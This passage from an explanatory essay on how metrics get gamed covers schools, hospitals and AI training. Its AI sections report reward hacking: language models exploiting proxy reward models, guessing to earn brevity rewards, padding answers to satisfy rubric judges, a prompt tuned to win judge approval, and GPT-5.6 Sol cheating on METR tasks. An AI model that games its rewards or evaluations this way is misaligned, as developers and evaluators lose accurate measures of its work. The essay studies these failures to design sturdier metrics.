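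Columbia attributed the errors to outdated or incorrect methods, so they may not have been deliberate. But they raised its position without making any class smaller. Including class size in a ranking of teaching is sensible and makes the ranking thicker in principle, but it also gives every university another figure it could misreport in its own favour. The errors at Columbia were found only after someone inside the university patiently went through the figures.

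### Can these cases show what thickness does?

QOF's breadth may have protected it from the worst abuses of the waiting-time targets, but the two schemes differed in too many other ways to tell from these cases. QOF offered doctors extra income and had no financial penalties, while under the waiting-time targets a hospital manager could lose her job. QOF also stopped rewarding improvement above a threshold, which most practices reached for most rewarded activities in the first year. After that, they had little reason to game the scheme. If the waiting-time targets had put as little pressure on hospitals, hospitals might have gamed them less too.

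Kentucky's scores inflated badly even though its test was thick, but scores on a multiple-choice test with the same rewards and sanctions might have inflated even more. To find out, the state would have had to assign the two kinds of test to schools at random and then give all students a third test that nobody could prepare for.

How much gaming researchers find also depends on what data they have. Doran and colleagues started with 428 possible indicators of good care and rejected many, including those for which practices' electronic records held no usable data. The unrewarded activities that remained were things like blood tests and prescriptions, and didn't include whether a doctor listens to a patient's worries or notices that she has stopped eating. Doctors can most easily neglect this kind of care without it showing up in the records, so a decline of a few points in blood tests may understate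 how much effort they shifted to rewarded activities.

Tower Hamlets, in east London, came closer to a direct comparison. Local health officials there offered practices the chance to leave QOF, without losing money, for a local payment scheme designed to encourage more holistic care. Of the 36 practices, 29 left. *Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) compared their QOF data with that of the seven that stayed, before and after the change, and found a small but statistically significant reduction in measured performance at the practices that left. But the practices had chosen whether to leave, and seven is a small comparison group. A practice that spent less time on QOF's indicators and more on patients with several illnesses could also have looked worse in the QOF data while giving better care.

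## What happened when AI systems were given richer metrics?

AI developers can test a richer metric under more controlled conditions than schools or hospitals can. They can train the same model twice on the same data, changing only the metric, and then check the results against a better measure that they kept out of training.

A reward model is a neural network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people would prefer. Developers use its scores as the metric when they train a language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing a complicated goal into one number, which may give a valid proof and a fabricated one the same score.

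### A model that stands in for the goal

Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of people in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In their experiment, a good answer is one that the gold model scores highly. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels, and then optimized a language model against each proxy. For the optimization, they tried both reinforcement learning, which changes the language model, and best-of-*n* sampling, which draws *n* answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

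Either way, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gold score, which starts at zero, closely followed these formulas:

*best-of-n: gold score* = *d*(α − β*d*)

*reinforcement learning: gold score* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α is how much real improvement the proxy offers at first, and β is how quickly it becomes misleading as the model moves away from its original behaviour. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, best-of-*n* reaches its highest gold score, 1.25, when *d* is 2.5, which means choosing among about 1,400 answers. When *d* reaches 5, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

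Larger reward models had a lower β. If β in the example falls to 0.1, the gold score peaks at 2.5 instead of 1.25, and the peak comes later, at *d* = 5. More training data also helped, once there were about 2,000 or more comparisons. A better proxy therefore allowed more optimization and a better result, but under these formulas the gold score still eventually falls.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because with such noise a higher score never predicts a worse answer. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to the extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

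The gold scores of the two language models tested, one with 1.2 billion parameters and one with 6 billion, peaked at almost the same distance, although Pan and colleagues had found that larger networks often exploited a faulty reward more. Adding a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, and worked much like stopping early.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a correction for length, a well-known fault, in methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's comparisons as the independent check and found that the same formula used for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too. The length correction changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline, and may have made it worse, since the optimizer could still exploit other faults.

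In Gao and colleagues' setup, the gold model is only a stand-in for what people want. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right. In an earlier project by other researchers, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to appear to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues' experiment can't detect this kind of failure because it treats the gold model as right by definition. The language models of 2022 were also too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) adds that earlier studies often take the proxy as given, without examining how far from the original model its preference data can be trusted.

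### Adding a second reward

One way to thicken a learned reward is to train several reward models and combine their scores. This helps with errors that differ between models, but not with errors they share. In a test reported in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, such an ensemble raised the true reward only slightly above the starting policy's.

Another way is to add a second reward. In *Multi-Reward Hacking* (October 2026), Li, Woo and colleagues trained language models on difficult mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for something else. In one experiment, the second reward was for using fewer than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), which a developer might well want. In another, it was for giving a negative number as the answer. This reward was deliberately flawed, since only about 5% of the problems have negative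 answers. The independent check was a set of new problems with known answers.

The table shows the results for a model called Qwen3-4B. "Solved" means that at least one of four attempts was correct.

| Reward | Solved, with brevity reward | Average length in tokens | Solved, with negative-number reward | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% | 3.9% |
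| Sum of the two | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% | 100% |
| 90% correctness, 10% other | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% | 4.1% |
| Lower of the two | 21.9% | 9 | 5.1% | 76.1% |
| Other reward counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% | 4.1% |

When trained on the sum of the correctness and brevity rewards, the model stopped working on the problems and guessed, using about nine tokens. Each reward was reasonable on its own, and short correct solutions exist, but the brevity reward was much easier to earn. If a real attempt at a hard problem succeeds 30% of the time and takes too many tokens, it earns 0.3 on average, while a short guess earns at least 1.

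In that example, weighting correctness at 90% would give honest work a higher reward, 0.27 against 0.1. But the training method, GRPO, generates a group of answers to each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short. The short one gets a reward of 0.1 and the rest get nothing, so its rescaled reward, or advantage, is 2.65. The advantage would be the same if brevity were worth 1 point or a thousandth of a point. So on problems the model can't yet solve, giving brevity a small weight doesn't stop training from favoring short, wrong answers.

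This makes weights hard to choose. A 10% weight on negative answers was harmless for Qwen3-4B, but the smaller Qwen3-1.7B ended up giving negative answers 99.9% of the time. Li and colleagues tried several weights on the smaller model, and the lower ones only delayed the collapse.

Scoring by the lower of two marks worked well for the school that divided its hours between reading and reasoning. It failed here, probably because both rewards are all-or-nothing. A correct but long solution earns nothing under this rule, so a lucky guess is the easiest way to earn any reward.

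Li and colleagues' rule gives credit for brevity only if the answer is correct. In their experiments, a wrong answer earned 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. Compared with training on correctness alone, the model solved slightly fewer problems, but its answers were 44% shorter. The same rule also worked for writing programs, with a second reward for speed. When the two rewards were simply added, Qwen3-4B wrote fast programs that didn't work, and it solved 35.0% of problems, down from 45.9% before training. Under Li and colleagues' rule it solved 59.5%, about the same as with correctness alone.

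This repair stopped the gaming by changing how the rewards combine, as the theory of structural fidelity would suggest. It needs one reward that is hard to earn without doing the work. Li and colleagues choose that reward by training briefly on each one separately and picking the one that changes the model least, because they expect a shortcut to cause a large change in behaviour. This method selected the correctness reward every time, but they acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee a good reward. Many goals, such as giving useful medical advice, have no known correct answer to check against.

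### Grading against long checklists

For goals like these, developers increasingly use rubrics. A rubric is a weighted list of criteria written for each question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be whether the answer tells the patient when to call an ambulance. A second language model, the judge, marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. This is a much thicker metric than one overall mark, and people can read the criteria.

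Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways rubric-based training can fail. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave things out. They trained a model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). They used a panel of three leading models from different companies as an independent check.

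To look for mistakes by the judge, the researchers took the criteria it had newly marked as met since the last check and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. A better judge made gaming much rarer but didn't end it. Both judges made similar kinds of mistakes, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

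The researchers then tested the rubric itself, using the medical model trained with the stronger judge. Comparing its answers with the original model's, the panel chose the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

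Mahmoud and colleagues think this is because about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on checking that claims were true or that something was absent. It is much easier to list what a good answer should include than to list every way it could mislead. The model's answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and nobody retrained the model with a better-balanced rubric to confirm the explanation. But it suggests that a long list of criteria can still be thin if most of them reward inclusion, and that adding more of them would make the problem worse.

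The panel is also a proxy, since its members are all language models and may share blind spots. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly avoids this problem by giving the judge a known bias, so researchers know in advance which fault a model might exploit.

### Hiding part of the checklist

If a model games a rubric by learning its fixed criteria, changing which criteria count might help. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step. They trained the model on rubric scores from a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they checked it on separate sets of medical and science questions, using a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much to run.

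Without dropout, the medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the weaker judge kept rising to 72%. The decline was steeper in science. The table shows the stronger judge's science scores for the largest model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Criteria removed at each step | Highest score | Average over steps 400–600 | Fall from highest score by step 600 |
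|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 21.5 points |
| About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 18.0 points |
| About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 16.4 points |

Dropout reduced the decline, but most of it still occurred. The benefits were generally smaller in medicine, where removing half the criteria made no difference to the smallest model's later average.

Random removal also works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, at least one remains seven times in eight and still rewards a model that has learned to open every answer with a tidy summary. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

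Dropout makes it harder for a model to rely on any one criterion, but it doesn't make any criterion a better measure of the goal, so it can't help if most of the remaining criteria are easy to game. When Li and colleagues applied it to three rewards at once, for correctness, brevity and negative answers, the model exploited the last two and got far fewer problems right.

### Preparing for the worst goal that fits the data

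Adding rewards or criteria requires knowing what is missing. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead assumes only that the true reward has a correlation of *r* with the proxy under the starting policy. The method searches the many rewards that fit this assumption for the one on which the current policy scores worst, trains the policy to do better on it, and repeats.

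If we measure rewards in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, the true reward must rise by at least

*r* × *g* − √(1 − *r*²) × √(*chi-squared divergence* − *g*²)

where *g* is the gain in the proxy. The guarantee applies as long as the policy does nothing that the starting policy never did. Suppose *r* is 0.7 and a new policy raises the proxy by 2. If its chi-squared divergence from the starting policy is 5, the true reward must rise by at least 0.69. If the divergence is 20, the true reward could fall by 1.46. The same proxy score can therefore be reassuring or worrying, depending on how unusual the behaviour behind it is.

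The paper compares this method with ORPO, the *Correlated Proxies* training method that applies a chi-squared penalty to a single proxy. The five tasks include simulations of traffic and pandemic policy. In the language-model task, a small reward model served as the proxy and a much larger one as the true reward. In the table, 0 is the average reward of the starting policy, and "worst case" is the lowest average reward under any true reward with the assumed correlation.

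| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, new method | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic policy | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood sugar control | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

ORPO's policy did worse than the starting policy on the true reward only in the pandemic task, where the new method turned the loss into a small gain. In three of the other four tasks, the new method earned less true reward than ORPO. The comparison slightly favors ORPO, because it used the setting for *r* that worked best on the true reward, which a real designer couldn't see.

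The new method improved the worst case in every task, sometimes enormously, but a designer whose proxy is already fairly good gives up some performance for protection she doesn't need. She also has to guess *r*. The method doesn't identify what the proxy leaves out, so the metric is no thicker than before.

### Changing the prompt instead of the model

The same faults can appear when nobody retrains the model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, September 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model: changing its weights (the numbers inside it), selecting among its answers, and rewriting its prompt. The paper has no new experiments on language models, but it describes a case from a working product. One change to a prompt raised the share of explanations that a judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had only adopted wording that the judge tended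 to approve, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

People can read a prompt, so some tricks are easier to spot there than among billions of weights. But limiting edits to one line does little to limit behaviour, because one line can change it a great deal. Best-of-*n* is more predictable, since its KL divergence from the original model can't exceed log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. But Wahi argues that we can't use this distance to tell which method is safest, because a small change may be enough to exploit a fault in the metric near the model's usual behaviour, and a large one may reach behaviour that the metric measures accurately.

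Wahi also disagrees that compressing a goal into one number makes gaming inevitable. A score that is always exactly 10 points too high still ranks every answer correctly. Wang and colleagues call gaming inevitable at one point, but their explanation also depends on an optimizer finding behaviour that is scored incorrectly.

### Repairing a benchmark

Developers also use metrics to compare finished models, and they compete hard for high scores. SWE-bench Verified is a well-known test of programming ability with 500 problems from real software projects. A solution counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. The benchmark is a corrected version of an earlier collection, which people screened to remove faulty problems.

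In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 benchmark problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of programming ability.

The faulty tests mattered less when models were weaker. If one model solves 20% of the problems and another solves 40%, the second is almost certainly better, even if 16% of the problems are faulty. Once models solve around 80%, many of the problems they still fail are faulty. A model can then gain a few points by guessing what a faulty test requires or by remembering the published solution, and neither makes it better at programming. Even people who have checked a metric carefully have to check it again when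 scores get high.

In 2026, OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, for faulty tests. Harder problems leave more room for improvement, but they still need tests that accept every correct solution and reject every wrong one.

### One model with three scores

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported three values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours. The values differ because METR counted cheating differently for each.

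No way of counting attempts that involved cheating is obviously right. If they count as failures, the estimate may be too low, because the model might have done some of those tasks honestly. If they count as successes, the estimate includes tasks the model never really did. Leaving them out doesn't solve the problem either, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

METR doesn't consider these figures robust, and it had already warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. But the highest figure is more than 20 times the lowest, so the rule for counting cheating affects the result more than most real differences between models would. METR could report this only because it checked how the model got its results as well as whether it passed. Recording only passes and failures would have produced a single number with no sign of the cheating.

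## How should a metric be designed if it can be gamed?

Checking for cheating, as METR did, takes more work than counting passes, so designers have to decide how much checking is worth the effort. They usually can't close the whole gap between the metric and the goal, but they may be able to make honest work the easiest way to get a high score. An optimizer that takes the easiest route to a high score then won't exploit the gap, even though it is still there.

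### How many checks are enough?

Suppose a clinic can get a high score by treating patients well, which takes 10 units of effort, or by inventing records, which takes 4. The designer can add checks, such as a pharmacy record that has to match the clinic's own. Each check adds 0.5 units for an honest clinic, which has to do the extra paperwork, and 2 units for a dishonest one, which has to invent another record that fits the rest.

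| Checks | Honest work | Gaming | Gaming at half the cost | Gaming at a quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 18 | 36 | 18 | 9 |
| 17 | 18.5 | 38 | 19 | 9.5 |

Honest work and gaming cost the same at four checks, so a fifth makes honest work cheaper. If a more capable optimizer can game the metric at half the cost, perhaps with software that invents consistent records, the designer needs more than 16 checks. If it can do so at a quarter of the cost, no number of checks is enough, because each one adds as much to an honest clinic's costs as to a dishonest one's, and gaming stays cheaper by 9.

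So we can't say how thick a metric has to be without knowing who will optimize it. Greater skill isn't a problem in itself. If a clinic can do everything at half the cost, including honest work, five checks are still enough. The difficult case is an optimizer that is much better at gaming than at the work. (At the other extreme, a thin metric can be useful if the optimizer is weak enough, as Marklund and colleagues proved.)

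Checks also discourage honest clinics. If a high score is worth 15 to a clinic, honest work leaves it 2.5 better off with five checks but 3.5 worse off with 17, so with 17 it would stop trying. The money for checks may do more good if spent on making honest work cheaper. For example, if the designer pays for a nurse who brings the cost of good treatment down from 10 to 3, an ordinary clinic has no reason to game the metric even without checks.

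The example assumes that every check requires a separate deception. Manheim points out that testing pupils in more subjects doesn't prevent gaming if they cheat on all the tests in the same way. The first check might then add 2 to the effort gaming takes, and the rest almost nothing.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that telling people how an algorithm evaluates them creates a serious risk of gaming only under four conditions. The proxy has to be imperfect enough to leave room for gaming, the information has to concern something people can change, the change has to be worth the effort or expense, and it has to raise their score without making them more deserving. A designer can therefore look for measures that people can't easily change except by improving.

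### What extra detail costs

Collecting the data for a thicker metric often takes time away from the work being measured, as when extra tests replace lessons.

More detail can also add noise. Suppose a department's score has an error variance of 1, and the designer adds a kindness rating based on a few questionnaires, with an independent error variance of 4. The combined error variance is 5, so the typical error is about 2.2 times as large. Unless departments differ a lot in kindness, the new score may rank them less reliably than the old one.

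Assessing qualities like kindness also requires discretion. Manheim says that ratings by fellow programmers don't reward fast, sloppy code, as a count of finished tasks might. But people can flatter their raters or try to look busy, and they may give their rivals low ratings if only some can win the reward. Discretion and detail also make it harder to compare a children's ward with a surgical one.

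Each component added to a metric is one more thing to exploit. Manheim notes that a complicated metric can be harder for participants to game, but it can also be harder for the designer to foresee how they will game it. Staff may struggle to tell what the metric rewards, which weakens its effect on honest work. Detailed rules can also prevent good work. If a school pays teachers for hours in the classroom, they have a reason to spend less time preparing lessons. The school could require set hours for preparation and every other useful activity, but teachers could then no longer choose what helps their own pupils most.

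### Making a metric harder to exploit

Manheim discusses four methods that can make gaming harder: diversification, secrecy, randomization and choosing the metric after the fact.

Diversification means using several measures that require different behaviour. Even a crude measure of something the metric would otherwise omit, such as hours of art lessons, reduces the pressure to drop it completely. Diversification also makes the metric more complicated. It fails when one trick works on all the measures, or when the added measure is easy to satisfy, for example if an art lesson consists of colouring in.

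*Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure* (Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a varied and changing set of proxies is a general defence against proxy failure. For example, the brain pursues many goals, such as eating, drinking and mating, and each is a proxy for evolutionary fitness. Proxy failure occurs when one goal takes over, as in addiction. The analogy may not carry over well to institutions, because natural selection adjusted the brain's goals by their effect on survival and reproduction, whereas the designer of a metric can rarely observe the goal it stands for.

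Keeping a metric secret works like an unseen exam. Pupils who know the syllabus but not the questions have a reason to study all of it. However, secrecy gives people less feedback, and they may think the system unfair. A metric also tends not to stay secret, because people can work it out from past rewards or persuade an insider to reveal it. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best if the designer uses a metric once and then changes it, as examiners do when they write new questions every year.

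Secrecy can also protect the people who do the judging. Cofone and Strandburg warn that officials and companies may claim to fear gaming when they really want to hide bias or poor work. They suggest showing an auditor, instead of the public, the parts that people could game. Much of the rest, such as the kind of data used to build the system, can be public because the people being judged can't change it. People inside an organisation can also game a system. In *Logics and practices of transparency and opacity in real-world applications* (2017), a tax official worried that if tax auditors knew a model's weights, they would base their investigations on their own idea of the model instead of its results.

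Randomization leaves part of the metric to chance, such as which components count or how much each one counts. Gaming a single component then brings less benefit on average, because that component may turn out not to matter. However, random weights don't reflect how important each component is, and two equally good departments can get different rewards. The method fails if gaming every component takes little effort.

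An evaluator who chooses the metric after seeing the results can leave out any measure that people have obviously gamed. If people know she may do this, they have less reason to game the measures. But they have to wait longer for feedback, and she can pick whichever measure favours her friends or justifies a decision she has already made. Manheim suggests allowing her only to drop or reweight measures on a list that people have already seen, or having an uninvolved third party make the choice.

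### When uncertainty is worth its cost

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses when an employer gains by hiding the weights. In the model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks. The worker finds one easier, but the employer doesn't know which. The paper proves that if she announces a fixed rate of pay for each task, she can't get both types of worker to do both tasks, even if she offers a choice of contracts. To get a surgeon who dislikes follow-up appointments to do them as well as operate, she would have to pay more for follow-up. But a surgeon who prefers follow-up would choose the same contract and do only follow-up.

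An employer can toss a coin to decide which task will pay more, and keep the result secret until the work is done. Suppose a surgeon has ten hours and produces 1.2 units of work for each hour of surgery or 1 unit for each hour of follow-up. The task chosen by the coin toss pays 1 per unit, and the other pays nothing. If she cares only about her average pay, she spends all ten hours on surgery. If she dislikes risk, and her satisfaction is the square root of her pay, she does best with about 5.5 hours of surgery and 4.5 of follow-up, which limits her loss if surgery turns out to pay nothing.

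Her pay is either 6.55 or 4.55, which averages 5.55. She would be equally satisfied with 5.50 for certain, so the employer pays about 0.05 extra because of the risk. The cost is small here, but it grows as the possible payments get further apart.

Ederer and colleagues find that hiding the weights can beat every fixed-rate contract in three situations:

- The worker only slightly prefers one task.
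- The worker strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little noise.
- The noise in the two measures is small or highly correlated.

Hiding the weights is the worse choice if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker hardly minds risk, or if the employer doesn't need the two tasks to be balanced.

These results compare secrecy only with fixed rates. Another published formula could produce the same behaviour at a lower cost. In the example, the employer could take the square root of the output from each task, average the two, and square the result. The surgeon would choose the same hours and get 5.50 for certain. Ederer and colleagues leave out such formulas because they are usually complicated and workers may not understand them.

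Other models give mixed results, so a designer shouldn't assume that secrecy will help. *Opaque Contracts* (2023) finds that a vague bonus scheme can benefit a firm because employees' expectations differ from what they get, but that the uncertainty also makes risk-averse employees do less. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) studies a system that classifies people who change their behaviour in a predictable way to get a better result. The system can make fewer mistakes if it reveals its random choices before people respond, because it then has more control over their responses. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey of this field, reports that hiding a rule can raise or lower its error.

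### Audits

An audit can deter gaming without adding paperwork for everyone. If a clinic cares only about its average gain, gaming doesn't pay when

*chance of detection* × *penalty* > *gain from gaming*

With five checks, the clinic that can game at half the cost saves 5.5 by gaming. If an audit has a 10% chance of catching it, any penalty above 55 makes honest work the better choice, so the audit can replace the other 12 checks. But a clinic that is good at gaming may also be good at hiding it. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the penalty must exceed 110, which may be more than the clinic can pay.

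Auditors can also accuse honest clinics by mistake. If this happens to 1% of them, being honest reduces the chance of a penalty by 9 percentage points instead of 10. The penalty then has to exceed about 61, and honest clinics lose 0.6 on average to false accusations. An audit works only if the auditor can recognize gaming. It is fairly easy to check whether a patient exists, but much harder to tell whether a surgeon turned someone away for a bad reason.

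### Reducing the pressure

A designer can also weaken the reward so that people have less reason to search for tricks. In the first example, a reward below 4 wouldn't make gaming worthwhile for an ordinary clinic, but it wouldn't make honest work worthwhile either. Weak rewards therefore depend on people who want to do the work anyway, like the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

Rewards can also stop at a fixed standard, as the payments to British family doctors did. Manheim expects salespeople who get a bonus for reaching a target to be less likely to steal credit from one another than those who try to sell as much as possible. But those just below the target still have a reason to cheat, and those above it may stop improving. A limit can also become a target. When airlines had to record their crews' hours on duty, they tried to schedule crews as close to the legal maximum as possible.

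Karwowski and colleagues propose a rule for stopping an AI system's training early. The designer first estimates the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward. As training continues, the proxy tends to rise more slowly per unit of change in the system's behaviour. Training stops when this rate falls below its maximum possible value multiplied by the sine of that angle. If the largest possible angle is 30 degrees, for example, training stops when the rate falls below half its maximum. Training further would lower at least one of the true rewards that fit the estimate.

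In their simulations, this rule prevented every decline in the true reward, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the task. It gave up this much because it stops when any possible true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. If the designer underestimates the angle, the result can be as bad as without the rule.

Neth discusses a more general version, in which people maximize a proxy until things seem to be getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. Neth mainly objects that it is often hard to tell whether things are getting worse, because some of what matters can't be measured and harm may appear late. A decline may also have another cause, such as a natural disaster, and maximizing the proxy may still be doing good. The rule proposed by Karwowski and colleagues doesn't require anyone to watch the true reward during training, but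 it has a similar problem, because the designer needs some knowledge of the true reward to estimate the angle. They suggest using expert judgement for this.

Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that this can lead to the best possible state if the proxy always covers the features where resources do the most and the least good. Their example is a website with four features. When revenue is at 2 and diversity is at 6, another unit of diversity takes three times the resources of another unit of revenue, although both are worth the same. The site should therefore shift resources from diversity to revenue. If it keeps making such trades and uses any spare resources, all four features end up at 5, which is the best state.

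Neth objects that the designer would have to measure every feature and know how much each one contributes to the true value, in which case she would hardly need a proxy. The features outside the current proxy also have to stay constant, which is hard to ensure if nobody can measure them. And the proof relies on Compactness, the condition that Neth rejects. Neth still accepts that changing a proxy can sometimes prevent failure.

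A designer who can't observe the true value can instead stop optimizing the metric when an independent check gets worse. This is more practical, but Neth's objections still apply. The check may not measure the feature that people are neglecting, may show the harm too late, or may get worse for an unrelated reason.

### Keeping one measure unrewarded

An independent check is most useful if nobody gains by doing well on it. The inflation in Kentucky's scores was discovered because its pupils also took a federal test that had no consequences for their schools. If the state had paid schools for their results on both tests, teachers would have had a reason to prepare pupils for both, and the second test would have been much less useful as a check on the first.

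A measure can easily lose its usefulness when it is put to a new purpose. Manheim describes a phonics check in British schools that researchers developed to identify children at risk of reading problems. It soon became a way to hold teachers and schools to account.

Using a check to make decisions can make it less informative even if nobody games it. Suppose a company has 20 equally good versions of a product and chooses the one that scores highest on a check with random error. On average, luck makes the winner's score too high by about 1.9 standard deviations of that error (the regressional effect again). The company therefore needs a new check to find out how good that version is. The same thing happens if a designer keeps adjusting a metric until the check stops showing a problem.

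A check that never affects any decision is useless, so the designer has to use it even though doing so reduces its value. She can limit the loss by using it only to decide whether to keep or revise the metric, not to reward anyone. People then have less to gain by influencing it, though they may still care if a bad result would end a scheme they like. She can also use a different sample each time and look at the results only on dates set in advance.

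### Judging a hospital department

Suppose a health authority wants to judge 40 hospital departments that replace worn-out hips. Its goal is for people who would benefit from a new hip to get one soon and safely, and then walk without pain. It records waiting times, serious complications, and patients' own ratings of their pain and walking before the operation and six months after. A department earns points for shorter waits and better ratings, but only if complications stay below a safety limit, because better walking for some patients doesn't make up for avoidable deaths among others.

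This leaves out whether the department turned away people it should have treated, how well staff explain things, how well junior surgeons learn, and how long the new hips last. The authority can partly check whether people were wrongly turned away by tracking everyone family doctors refer. It has no good measure of how well staff explain things or junior surgeons learn, so it leaves those to ordinary supervision. It can record how long the hips last, but the results will come too late for a yearly bonus.

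It also has to compare similar patients. Suppose department A succeeds with 95% of mild cases and 70% of severe ones, while department B succeeds with 90% and 60%. A is better at both, but if 80 of A's 100 patients are severe cases and only 20 of B's 100 are, A's overall success rate is 75% and B's is 84%. The authority therefore compares each department's results with results for similarly ill patients elsewhere, which gives departments a reason to record patients as sicker than they are.

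Before the scheme starts, the authority asks surgeons how they would game it, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". They might turn away frail patients, exaggerate severity, encourage patients to rate their pain higher before the operation, or withhold the second questionnaire from unhappy patients. They could also delay follow-up appointments to make room for new patients, as the English eye clinic did.

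The surgeons may not suggest every useful measure. *Relying on the Metrics of Evaluated Agents* (Wang, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) shows in a theoretical model that people being evaluated prefer to reveal measures that identify their hardest tasks and to conceal those that identify their easiest. Surgeons would probably be quick to propose a code for difficult operations, but the authority may have to find its own way to identify the easy ones.

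The authority adds three checks. An outside firm sends out the two questionnaires and calls anyone who doesn't reply. The waiting-time measure includes follow-up appointments. Each year, an auditor compares 60 randomly chosen records in each department with the patients' scans and notes. If 5% of a department's records exaggerate severity, and the auditor can recognize them, the auditor has a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single wrong record may be an honest mistake, so it leads to a larger audit rather than directly to a penalty. The authority publishes everything except which records the auditor will choose.

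A department can earn at most £60,000 a year, which it has to spend on equipment or training. The bonus stops rising once results reach a good standard. Suppose exaggerating severity could add £20,000. If the larger audit confirms that the exaggeration was deliberate, the department repays the £20,000 and loses the next year's £60,000. Exaggerating then loses money on average if the chance of getting caught is above 25%.

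To find out whether the metric is working, the authority starts the scheme in 20 of the 40 departments, chosen at random. A year after referral, an outside physiotherapist tests how well 20 people from each department can walk, including some whom the departments turned away. No one is rewarded for the results, and with only 20 people from each department, they are too imprecise to rank departments, so the authority has little temptation to try.

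They are much more precise for comparing the two groups. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 on a 100-point scale, the average of 400 people has a standard error of 1, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 1.4. A gap of 3 points is then unlikely to be chance. (Patients in the same department tend to resemble one another, so in practice the authority would need more people.)

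The authority decides in advance to suspend the bonus if the departments in the scheme do at least 3 points worse on the walking test, even if their rewarded scores are rising. It will keep collecting the data and look for patients who walk badly despite improved ratings, and for patients whom departments wrongly turned away. The comparison group helps with Neth's problem of finding the cause, because a bad flu season would affect both groups. It doesn't help with delayed harm, such as a carelessly fitted hip that may take ten years to come loose, so the authority still needs senior surgeons to watch how their colleagues operate.
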